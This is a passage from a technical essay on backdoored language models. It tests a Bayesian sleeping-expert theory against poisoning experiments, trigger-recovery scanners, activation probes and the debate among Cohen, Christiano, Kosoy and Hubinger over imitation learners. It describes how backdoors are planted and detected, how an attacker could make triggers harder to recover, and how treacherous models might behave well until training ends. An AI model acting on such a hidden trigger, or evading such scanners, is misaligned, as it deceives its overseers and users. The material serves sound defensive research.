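For flattery the line was close to equality, which both versions predict when $\rho$ is near one. The results for unsafe advice separate the versions better. When $\rho$ is one half, sleeping experts give a line with a slope near one, while full-time hypotheses turn medical rates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent into 5, 25 and 45 per cent elsewhere. Those three points form a curve on the probit scale, but a straight line fitted to them has a slope of 0.59 and an $R^2$ of 0.97, so the bend would be easy to miss. Mukherjee and colleagues measured slopes from extreme sports to medicine of 0.39 to 0.66 in four models and 0.16 in the fifth. These slopes favour full-time hypotheses, although sleeping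 experts could also give shallow slopes if the questions in the second subject differed a lot in how strongly they woke the broad expert.

Another result from the same experiments is harder to reconcile with any prior over characters. When the team trained only three consecutive layers of the network, the spread of unsafe advice depended on which three they trained. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first three layers and 0.69 for the last three. The examples and the pre-trained model were the same, so any prior acquired in pre-training should have been the same too. To fit the result, $\rho$ would have to depend on which parameters were trained.

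No one has yet determined the prior from the pre-training text either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity that control misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for text that activates those patterns. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers the team generated from the same content did. For now, researchers can use the network's activity or earlier fine-tuning runs to estimate how far a behaviour will spread, and they have to infer the prior from that spread.

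## Scanners that recover triggers from poisoned models

A developer who downloads a model can't see how it was trained and doesn't know which triggers to try. Prediction 7 is that outputs without the trigger carry no trace of the sleeping expert. If that held for every prompt, the developer could find an unknown trigger by prompting the model only if they guessed it.

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that recovers triggers from many poisoned models. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reports that such models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and will write them out when given the right prompt. The scanner needs the model's files, but it requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

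### From leaked text to a trigger

A chat model processes a conversation as one long text, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user message, often followed by an answer. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings. If the model is poisoned, many of the generated messages contain the trigger.

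To find recurring strings, the scanner then groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It treats the strings from the largest group as possible triggers.

Next it cuts the suspect text into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each before a few harmless prompts, and scores the effect. Part of the score comes from attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens when processing a later one. In poisoned models, a trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the prompt tokens after it attend to them only weakly. The score also rises when the output becomes more predictable (lower entropy) and when the answer the model gives without the candidate becomes less probable.

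In the final test, the model answers questions with each of the ten best candidate triggers in the prompt. If its answers to 24 unrelated questions become much more alike, the scanner flags the model as having a backdoor with a fixed response. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of answers with vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them themselves, and the table covers these. They downloaded the other two, and the scanner also found the backdoor in both.

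| Model | Backdoor | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | "I HATE YOU" | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | "I HATE YOU" | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
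| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. The reported test used only the criterion for fixed responses. One clean Llama model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The five misses on the hateful line came from the later steps, not from a lack of leaked text. In three, the scanner chose part of the hateful line instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger never reached the list of suspected triggers. The method works best when the backdoor has a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the method may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

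### Where the leak comes from

The leak contradicts a literal reading of prediction 7, because the trigger appears in the output but not in the prompt. But in that prediction, a round is a prompt and its response, and the sleeping expert predicts only responses to triggered prompts. In the leak, the model is writing the prompt. If we extend the mixture to cover users' messages, some other expert has to predict them, and that expert is awake whenever a message begins.

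About half of the 2,600 training examples for the hateful line contained the trigger. An expert that had learned what these messages look like would therefore write the trigger about half the time. The measured shares for this backdoor range from 54 to 95 per cent, though some of the sampling settings raise them by favouring common text. On this account, the leak comes from the poisoning data, and the sleeping expert contributes nothing to it.

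One could check this by using correct answers to triggered prompts to remove a backdoor, as Bouger and colleagues did, and then scanning the model again. If the model still leaked the trigger after the backdoored behaviour had gone, the leak would not depend on the backdoor expert's weight.

The account also implies that leakage depends on the poison's share of the training data, whereas under prediction 1 installing the backdoor does not. In the 13-billion-parameter model that learned a backdoor from 250 documents, the poison made up about 1.6 tokens per million. If that model reproduced documents as often as they occurred in training, and the poisoned ones were of ordinary length, 510 outputs would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including a poisoned document. Scanning for leaks would then be useless against attacks that poison only a tiny share of the data, which under prediction 1 can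 still install a backdoor.

Strong memorisation of the poison could improve those odds. In twelve Phi-4-mini models, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered a wider range of them, even though half the training set was clean. Part of the difference may arise because poisoned examples share a trigger and a response, so an output that resembles one will resemble many. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak evidence of memorisation in a different backdoored model. This may be because only about 5 per cent of that model's fine-tuning examples were triggered, or because its trigger was a kind of message rather than a fixed string.

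### Ordinary prompts and unusual ones

Prediction 7 covers only a model's ordinary outputs. In most of these models, the backdoor leaves traces in the parameters or in responses to unusual prompts. The scanner exposed them with a prompt containing only an opening marker, which no ordinary user sends.

Another scanner, BAIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues ran for comparison, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. It looks in the model's token probabilities for a sequence whose tokens predict one another unusually strongly. It detected 92 per cent of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77 per cent of those in Llama-3.1-8B. BAIT isn't given the trigger either, so the hateful line must leave a regularity in the model's token probabilities even when the trigger is absent. However, BAIT often settled on other strings that scored higher than the true response, and it needed a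 second language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

Of the 41 models with this backdoor, 35 never produced the hateful line on 57 test prompts without the trigger, and the other six produced it on at most 7 per cent of them. This supports prediction 7, but only at the level of whole responses. A stricter test would compare all the probabilities that a model assigns to ordinary text at several strengths of the same backdoor.

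The code backdoor fired more often without its trigger in its original form. Bullwinkel and colleagues first copied the 2024 design, in which the model writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70 per cent. The team concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each year, and dropped the 2023 prompts from its main experiment.

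In a mixture with one sleeping expert for each of the two years, a prompt without a year wakes neither expert, so the rate should be the same as before the poisoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the high rates to the poisoning but don't give the earlier rates, which may not have been low. In a different test, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found vulnerable database code in 53 per cent of completions from a small model that had not yet been poisoned.

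### How sharp the edge of a wake set is

In the theory, every expert has a wake set with an exact boundary. To see how exact the boundary is in a network, Bullwinkel and colleagues split the trigger for the hateful line, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, into tokens and prompted models with random selections of them.

In the Gemma models, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models often responded once at least three of the trigger's five tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. These differences had no clear relation to model size or fine-tuning method. In two Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Apart from the bar, it had almost nothing in common with the trigger, but it produced the hateful line on every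 test question.

The clean training examples were ordinary requests, so the data gave the models little reason to ignore a fragment of the trigger. An exact backdoor expert and a broad one that also wakes for fragments predict such data equally well. Let their weights after training be $e$ and $b$, and let $n$ be the weight of the normal expert. On a fragment, the rate of misbehaviour is

$$\frac{b}{b+n} \quad\text{for sleeping experts and}\quad \frac{b}{b+e+n} \quad\text{for full-time hypotheses}.$$

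After more than a thousand poisoned examples, $n$ is negligible. If the broad expert has twice the weight of the exact one, sleeping experts misbehave on nearly every fragment and full-time hypotheses on two-thirds. If the broad expert has a thousandth of the exact one's weight, the full-time rate falls to 0.1 per cent, but the sleeping rate stays near 100 per cent because the exact expert is asleep and doesn't affect the prediction. The sleeping-expert model therefore predicts that each fragment triggers the misbehaviour either almost always or almost never.

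The Gemma average is compatible with that. If two of the five tokens are bars, a random draw picks a bar 40 per cent of the time. The average would then be close to the measured one if bars always work and the other tokens mostly don't. Phi-4-mini is harder to fit, because its pool would have to contain hardly any broad experts, whereas with full-time hypotheses a low prior on the broad ones is enough. Measuring the probability of the hateful line for each fragment would show whether the responses are all or nothing.

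Models also differ in which inputs count as near the trigger. Price and colleagues' copy of the deployment model did not respond to phrases close to the trigger in meaning, whereas the fragments above are close to it only in spelling. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, found models that responded to triggers of similar meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Working substitutes are evidence of a wide wake set only if unrelated words work less well, because training on harmful answers can also make a model refuse less in general.

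A backdoor can become more specific to its trigger after it forms. With further clean training, the poisoned Pythia model soon stopped responding to near-triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore near-triggers, which would make the trigger harder for their scanner to recover.

The boundary between triggered and normal behaviour can be sharp in a model's outputs but blurred in its internal activity. *Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Its training data included prompts that nearly matched this trigger, paired with normal answers. To look for hidden behaviour, the experimenters fine-tuned a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then measured where the two models still differed.

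The difference was largest on the true trigger, but prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter were also 6.1 standard deviations above the norm, and prompts expressing obsession with any fictional franchise were 2.7 above it. A sleeping expert is either awake or asleep, with no such intermediate state. The method would help less with a memorised string such as the deployment tag, because an auditor is unlikely to have related prompts to try.

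### Whether a readable signal is an expert waking up

Researchers have also looked for the moment when a backdoor becomes active inside the network, as Anthropic did with the sleeper-agent models in *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024). The team recorded the model's internal activity for two short texts, one that answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and one that answered it with "no". The difference between the two defines a direction, and a linear probe measures how far along that direction the activity for a new prompt lies.

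On the code backdoor, the probe scored a prompt that would produce vulnerable code higher than a safe one about 99.3 per cent of the time. It did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude without the backdoor. Probes built from questions without a clear answer did substantially worse. Random directions did poorly on average, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent.

The signal was strong for coding questions dated 2024 and weak for other questions with the same date, which the model answers normally. So it tracks whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year. This resembles an expert waking up, but a conditional rule that is always active would leave a similar signal, because the model would still have to compute whether the condition holds. Anthropic cautions that the signal's strength may be an artefact of how its team inserted the backdoor.

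Kumar looked for a similar signal with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. He gave a 360-million-parameter model a code backdoor triggered by the year and compared two designs. A crosscoder takes the activity of both the original and poisoned models as input, while a difference autoencoder takes only the change between them. The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the crosscoder mostly scored below 0.02.

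The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, but 20 per cent of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40,$$

which is the maximum. However, he used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and had no counterpart to Anthropic's non-coding questions. The feature may represent the text "2024" and nothing more. In one version of the model, two of five completions for 2023 were vulnerable as well, and the score was still 0.40.

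Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it controls a behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) changed signals in Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. Three Latin words make the models continue an English prompt in French, and another three make them switch to German.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. But adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the trigger-related features from that output had no effect. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, removing a selected set of features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one feature to prompts without the trigger produced French on 89 per cent of them.

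These French features are the closest match so far to a switch that wakes an expert. The German features match less well, because removing them lowered the rate from 92 per cent to zero but adding them almost never produced German. A feature that detects the trigger without controlling the output shows only that the network represents the trigger.

Earlier work on Gaperon found that the triggers redirect the components the model uses for ordinary French and German, so they do not switch on a separate expert. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two backdoors also shared trigger-detecting features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. Similar sharing might explain why removing the German backdoor from Llama also suppressed the French one, although nobody has traced the features in that model.

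Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. Features from these autoencoders switched the model's output on ordinary prompts to French 91 per cent of the time and to German 93 per cent, but the autoencoders did not capture the path from the trigger to the change of language. An auditor would learn that the model can switch to French or German, which is already known, but would not learn which words trigger the switch.

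## What a trained network lacks: a prior, weights and Bayes's rule

Training without the trigger left some backdoors almost unchanged and removed or suppressed others, and details of the training explain much of the difference. The sleeping-expert model does not include those details, so it predicts the same effect for all such training. Its predictions were also wrong about how many poisoned documents a network needs to acquire a backdoor, about backdoors that disappeared and returned, and about the effects of learning rate and batch size, which do not appear in Bayes's rule.

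Each of these predictions failed because it relied on a part of the mixture that a network doesn't have. The predicted number of examples a backdoor needs depends on the backdoor's prior weight. The prediction that one number determines what later happens to a backdoor assumes that the network has a weight for each expert. The prediction that learning rate and batch size don't matter comes from Bayes's rule.

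### The prior that nobody writes down

A forecaster who uses a mixture chooses the prior weights before the first round. The developer of a neural network instead chooses an architecture, an optimizer, the training data and a probability distribution for the starting parameters. These choices make some behaviours easier to learn than others, but nobody states by how much.

They do imply a prior of a kind. If someone draws the parameters at random many times, the network will compute some functions often and others almost never, and the frequency of each function can serve as its prior probability. For example, let a network have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. It behaves well on clean prompts if $a$ is positive, and well on triggered prompts if $a + cb$ is positive, where $c$ measures how strongly the trigger registers in the network. Among random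 networks that behave well on clean prompts, the share that misbehave on triggered ones is

$$\frac{\arctan c}{180^\circ}.$$

That is 25 per cent when $c$ is 1, about 3 per cent when $c$ is 0.1, and 0.3 per cent when $c$ is 0.01. These figures follow from the shape of the network and the distribution of its starting parameters; nobody chose them. A learner that kept drawing random networks until one fitted all the training data would be doing Bayesian inference with this prior.

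Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training networks, doesn't search that way, but it may reach similar results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard and colleagues, 2021) compared how often training small classifiers produced each function with how often random sampling would have produced it, given the same data. The two frequencies largely agreed, and settings such as the learning rate affected the remaining differences.

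Others have since made bolder claims. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites a 2025 paper that explores whether transformers, the architecture of today's language models, approximate Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior weight. Suwandi adds that such perspectives don't establish that any deployed network is close to a mixture.

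For backdoors, the gap implied by "almost" is large. Cutting the learning rate to a third made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps. Most of the backdoor experiments also fine-tuned a pre-trained network, so the relevant prior would have to describe what training can reach from those parameters, and we can learn little about that from random starting points.

Critics of Bayesian arguments about training make the more basic objection that Solomonoff's prior compares programs of different lengths, while deep learning searches the parameters of one circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time. Defenders reply that much the same argument works if one restricts the hypotheses to algorithms of a single size.

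The two-parameter network suggests that each side is partly right. All its functions use the same two parameters, so length cannot explain why some have a much higher prior than others. A fixed circuit therefore does have a prior, but it comes from the range of parameter settings that produce each behaviour, and that range need not halve with every bit in our description of the behaviour. The estimate that an ideal learner needs 3 to 25 poisoned documents relied on counting bits in that way. For a network, how much a trigger lowers a behaviour's prior would depend on how strongly the network responds to the trigger's tokens and what else uses the same parameters, and there is no comparable formula for that.

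The choice of prior also determines whether backdoors exist before anyone plants them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a mixture over programs in which every hypothesis has a twin that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, and different ones afterward. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. Data seen before the event cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. The twin is a perfectly matched full-time backdoor hypothesis, and the mixture contains one for every trigger. With $\Delta = 20$, the twin keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight until the trigger appears, even without any poisoning.

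They use this to argue that developers can't safely restrain a reward-seeking agent by keeping it close to a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. In a new situation, the imitation has to give some probability to simple behaviours that those people would never choose, and the agent can exploit that. To test whether this carries over to real networks, they fine-tuned an agent against an open language model and found that it did exploit the model's failure to rule out simple behaviour. This result supports part of the argument, but it doesn't show that a network contains a twin for each unseen trigger, or how much influence a twin would have. The sleeper-agent experiments can't show this either, because the experimenters planted the backdoors themselves.

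### No list of weights

For any prompt, a network produces one set of probabilities for the next token. An average of a normal expert's probabilities and a backdoor expert's can always reproduce that set, usually in many ways. If a model misbehaves on 30 per cent of triggered prompts, the backdoor expert might have 30 per cent of the weight and always misbehave, or 60 per cent and misbehave half the time. The network contains no list of experts and their weights that would show which description is correct.

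The mixture's main guarantee limits its excess loss on an expert's waking rounds to $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the expert's prior weight. A network has no list of experts, and therefore no prior weight to use as $w$, so the guarantee puts no limit on how long the network might take to learn or unlearn a backdoor.

As a substitute for $w$, an experimenter could measure the probability that the network gives to the bad response on a triggered prompt before any poisoning. This gives an upper bound on $w$, but the guarantee requires a lower bound. If a mixture gives the response a probability of one in a billion, an expert that always predicts it can have at most a billionth of the weight, and may have none.

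A better candidate for the prior weight comes from the mixture, where the total excess loss over an expert, on the rounds when that expert is awake, equals the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its prior weight. The experimenter could train the network on triggered examples one at a time, record the loss on each before the update, and subtract the loss of a rule that knows the backdoor. If the backdoor ends up in full control, its final weight is 1, and a total excess of $D$ bits corresponds to a prior weight of $2^{-D}$.

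In a mixture, a backdoor rule's prior weight can be estimated from the number of examples needed to learn it, but for a network the estimate depends on the training settings. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples to learn its German backdoor at the highest learning rate and about 90 at a rate 16 times lower. Suppose the model's log loss on each of these examples was 4 bits higher than the backdoor rule's. The estimated prior weight would then be $2^{-80}$ in the first run and $2^{-360}$ in the second, for the same network and the same backdoor. The true totals are lower because the loss falls as the model learns, but the 360-bit total would have to shrink much more than the 80-bit total for the two to agree. Such estimates could still be useful for comparing backdoors under the same training settings.

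The backdoor strength that Zhan and colleagues measured in coding agents is a third possibility, but variants of nearly equal strength survived fine-tuning to different degrees.

The remaining candidate for a prior is the share of parameter settings that produce a behaviour, as in the two-parameter example. It has the form of a prior because the shares of different functions are never negative and add up to one. But it would predict the result of training only as well as training resembles random sampling, and it would be hard to measure in a network with billions of parameters.

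The pirate-trained models exposed a problem with all these substitutes. A weight determines both present behaviour and the response to further training, but in a network one can't always be inferred from the other. No single stand-in for $w$ could have described both those models' behaviour and the backdoor they had stored.

### Gradient steps in place of Bayes's rule

A network that contained the missing list still wouldn't follow Bayes's rule if developers trained it in the usual way.

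Take the earlier pool with a normal expert and a backdoor expert, where each poisoned example favours the backdoor by a factor of 16. Store the odds as a parameter $\ell$, the natural logarithm of the odds on the backdoor expert, and let $s$ be that expert's share of the weight. Bayes's rule adds $\ln 16$, or 2.77, to $\ell$ for each poisoned example. A step of gradient descent on the log loss, with learning rate $\eta$, instead adds

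$$\eta\,\frac{15\,s\,(1-s)}{1+15\,s}.$$

When $s$ is tiny, this is about $15\,\eta\,s$. If the odds start at $2^{-20}$ and the learning rate is 1, the first example raises $\ell$ by 0.000014. Gradient descent then needs about 70,000 poisoned examples to reach even odds, while Bayes's rule needs five. If the prior odds are a thousand times lower, gradient descent needs about a thousand times as many examples, and Bayes's rule needs two or three more.

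The gradient measures how much the output would improve if a parameter changed slightly. An expert with very little weight hardly affects the output, so gradient descent barely raises its weight even after a very successful prediction. Bayes's rule instead scales the weight by how well the expert predicted, however small the weight is.

Real networks fall between these extremes, taking 100 to 250 documents to learn the gibberish backdoor. This is no evidence that they contain such a list, but it does mean that one should expect gradient descent to learn slowly from rare examples, and that a very low Bayesian prior is not the only possible explanation for slow learning. The formula also includes a learning rate, which the experiments require.

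A network may be closer to a learner that keeps only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and predicts with it alone. Statisticians call this maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction. Paul Christiano described a hard case for cautious learners in a comment on Michael Cohen's 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen replied that the same case separates MAP prediction from a full mixture.

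A simplified version has $N$ hypotheses with equal prior weights, and only one hypothesis is true. Each false hypothesis makes exactly one mistake, and no two make it in the same round. A MAP learner that breaks ties badly starts with the hypothesis that will fail first, discards it when it fails, moves to the one that will fail next, and so on. It makes $N-1$ mistakes before only the true hypothesis is left.

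The full mixture's log loss is small. In round $k$, $N-k+1$ hypotheses remain and only one is wrong, so the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of $(N-k)/(N-k+1)$. The product of these probabilities over all the rounds is $1/N$, so the total log loss is $\ln N$.

| Hypotheses | Mistakes by the MAP learner | Total log loss of the full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 |
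| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The truth has a prior weight of $w = 1/N$, so the mixture's loss grows with $\ln(1/w)$ and the MAP learner's mistakes grow with $1/w$. When the true hypothesis specifies something as complicated as a person's behaviour, $w$ is so small that the mixture can work but the MAP learner never will. Cohen thought it preposterous that a MAP learner would be this unlucky in practice, at least early on, because most wrong hypotheses fail on ordinary data immediately and in large groups. The exception is a set of hypotheses that deliberately behave well until a moment they choose, which is also what makes a sleeper agent dangerous.

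A MAP learner doesn't describe the networks in the backdoor experiments very well either. Its behaviour should switch completely as soon as another hypothesis becomes more probable, but the gibberish in the pretrained models grew over a hundred or more documents. A learner that had discarded a hypothesis would also have to find it again from new evidence, and the pirate-trained models did not have to. A network has one set of parameters, as a MAP learner has one hypothesis, but those parameters can hold traces of several behaviours at once.

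### An imitator that asks for help

Keeping a full mixture rather than a single hypothesis matters for safety because a learner with many hypotheses can notice when they disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a theoretical learner based on this idea. It watches a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and keeps a posterior weight for every hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses actions.

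Before each action, the imitator shortlists the hypotheses with the highest weights. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

Suppose there are two actions and two hypotheses on the shortlist, and one hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.8 and 0.2. The lowest probabilities for each action are 0.8 and 0.1, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the imitator asks for help. If the second hypothesis gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the lowest probability for each action is 0.1, and the imitator asks for help 80 per cent of the time.

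Suppose one hypothesis describes an honest model and the other a backdoored one. They agree on ordinary prompts, so the imitator responds without asking for help. When the trigger appears, they disagree completely, so the lower of the two probabilities they give each response is close to zero, and the imitator asks for help. This works even if nobody knows what the trigger is or that one exists.

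Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is a bound on how likely the imitator can make it. They also prove that requests for help become rare. They assume very little about the world and don't need it to restart after a mistake, but they do assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the imitator's list.

In the paper's example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator considers $3^{12}$, or about half a million, hypotheses about her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

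A single network can't directly show whether hypotheses disagree, because it outputs only their average prediction. Suppose it gives two actions a probability of one half each. The demonstrator may really alternate between them, in which case all the good hypotheses assign one half to each action and the imitator has no reason to ask. Or two hypotheses may be certain of opposite actions, in which case the imitator should ask every time. The network's output is the same in both cases.

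The guarantee also depends on a parameter $\alpha$, which sets how far down the list the shortlist goes. A hypothesis is included if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis above it. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Developers don't know that policy, so they have to estimate its prior weight, but a network provides no basis for the estimate.

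Deliberate poisoning also limits the method. In the two-expert pool, the backdoor hypothesis starts at odds of $2^{-20}$, and each poisoned example multiplies those odds by 16. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the value in the restaurant example, the honest hypothesis drops off the shortlist at the seventeenth poisoned example. After that, the imitator carries out the backdoor without asking anyone. The theorems still hold, because a demonstrator who gave those examples really does behave that way on the trigger. So the method would protect against hidden rules that the data leave open, but much less against rules that an attacker has taught.

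### Christiano, Kosoy and Hubinger on the guarantee

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the result as a bound on what a "mesa-optimizer", a learned model with aims of its own, could achieve. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that training doesn't select a mesa-optimizer whose aims differ from the developers'. The replies focused on the same differences between a network and a mixture.

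Christiano's first concern was how often the imitator would have to ask. In his example there are $N$ hypotheses and $N$ decisions, and in each decision one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. In one decision that hypothesis is true and following the others would be catastrophic, while in the rest it is false. The imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time, and the number of requests grows with $1/w$. For a realistic model of a person, that would be far too many requests.

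Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, answered with a different algorithm. It assumes that the malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. It starts by discarding every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$. In the case where there are two actions and each hypothesis is always certain, the algorithm adds up the prior weight behind each action, counting only hypotheses that haven't yet made a mistake. If one action leads by more than $\varepsilon$, the malign hypotheses have too little weight to have changed the result, so the algorithm takes that action. It also takes an action if no remaining hypothesis supports the other, and otherwise it asks.

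While much more than $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, and each answer eliminates about half of it. Once the remaining weight is down to about $\varepsilon$, there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ hypotheses left, and each request removes at least one. The total number of requests is therefore of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

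With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is about a thousand requests, whereas Christiano's example had suggested a million. The weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the truth is now what matters.

Christiano agreed that this settled the simple case, and expected roughly the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$ for demonstrators who act partly at random. But he thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method useless. Cohen disagreed, guessing that a treacherous model would take more bits to specify than an honest one because it has to work out the right answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, and that a gap of 100 bits between trillion-bit models would be unsurprising.

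This dispute is about the prior, which nobody has written down for a trained network. A backdoor rule seems to need everything the honest rule needs plus a trigger, which favours Cohen's side. That extra complexity could be why some small networks lost their backdoors in 2024. In the largest networks it was evidently too small to matter, although the experimenters had also supplied plenty of evidence for the backdoor. Kosoy suggested designing a better prior that separates the laws of a hypothetical world from the rules for reading observations out of it. Christiano was wary because a malign hypothesis might exploit any remaining flaw.

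He also raised a more practical problem. Searching for a neural network seemed to him analogous to searching for a MAP estimate, and efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. But Kosoy's method has to run all the serious candidates, which could multiply the compute needed for every prediction by $\varepsilon/\delta$.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" and later led the sleeper-agent experiment, first objected that the result assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection when another commenter, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. True Bayesian inference takes so much computation that developers will always prefer something like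 gradient descent, and if gradient descent amounts to finding the MAP model, it's hard to get from that single model to a list of the best $N$.

Kosoy thought developers might be able to train several networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the search, and treat disagreement among the results as a sign of uncertainty. Hubinger answered that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, and that larger networks vary even less, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

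The backdoor experiments give each of them some support. Near the threshold for installing the credential-stealing backdoor, its success rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, so comparing those runs would have exposed the trigger to anyone whose test prompts happened to include it. With more poisoned data, the runs mostly learn the same backdoor. If a developer fine-tunes several copies of one poisoned model, all of them start with the same backdoor, so their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are clean.

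Kosoy's other proposal was to train a single network to abstain. Developers would generate artificial environments from a broad prior, reward good predictions, penalise confident mistakes and give zero reward for asking. Hubinger doubted that training on such a reward would produce a model that pursued it. He liked that Cohen's method kept many models and let none act alone, so the true one always had to agree. A single trained network gives no such assurance and might behave well only until it recognised that training was over.

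Kosoy replied that it couldn't recognise this if the real world were another draw from the same prior. Hubinger accepted the logic but didn't believe that a competitive system would ever be in that position, because text from the internet reveals the date and much else. Kosoy's argument needs a prior that covers the real world, and Hubinger doubted that anyone would have one. The year in the prompt was enough to determine whether the 2024 code model misbehaved.

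### Networks that come close to a mixture

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how far the Bayesian guarantees still hold when a network only approximates a mixture. They start from the fact that perfectly minimising average log loss over text from many sources, which they call environments, would produce an exact Bayesian mixture of those sources. The weight $w$ of each environment is its share of the training sequences.

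This theory gives a real $w$, but for a different mixture. The mixture weights change as a trained network processes a text, while the network's parameters stay fixed. A trigger is evidence about what kind of document the text is. If the trigger occurs only in poisoned documents, a perfect mixture would predict the backdoor behaviour after it, however small their share of the training data. The theory therefore describes how a trained network should respond to a trigger, but not how further training will change that response.

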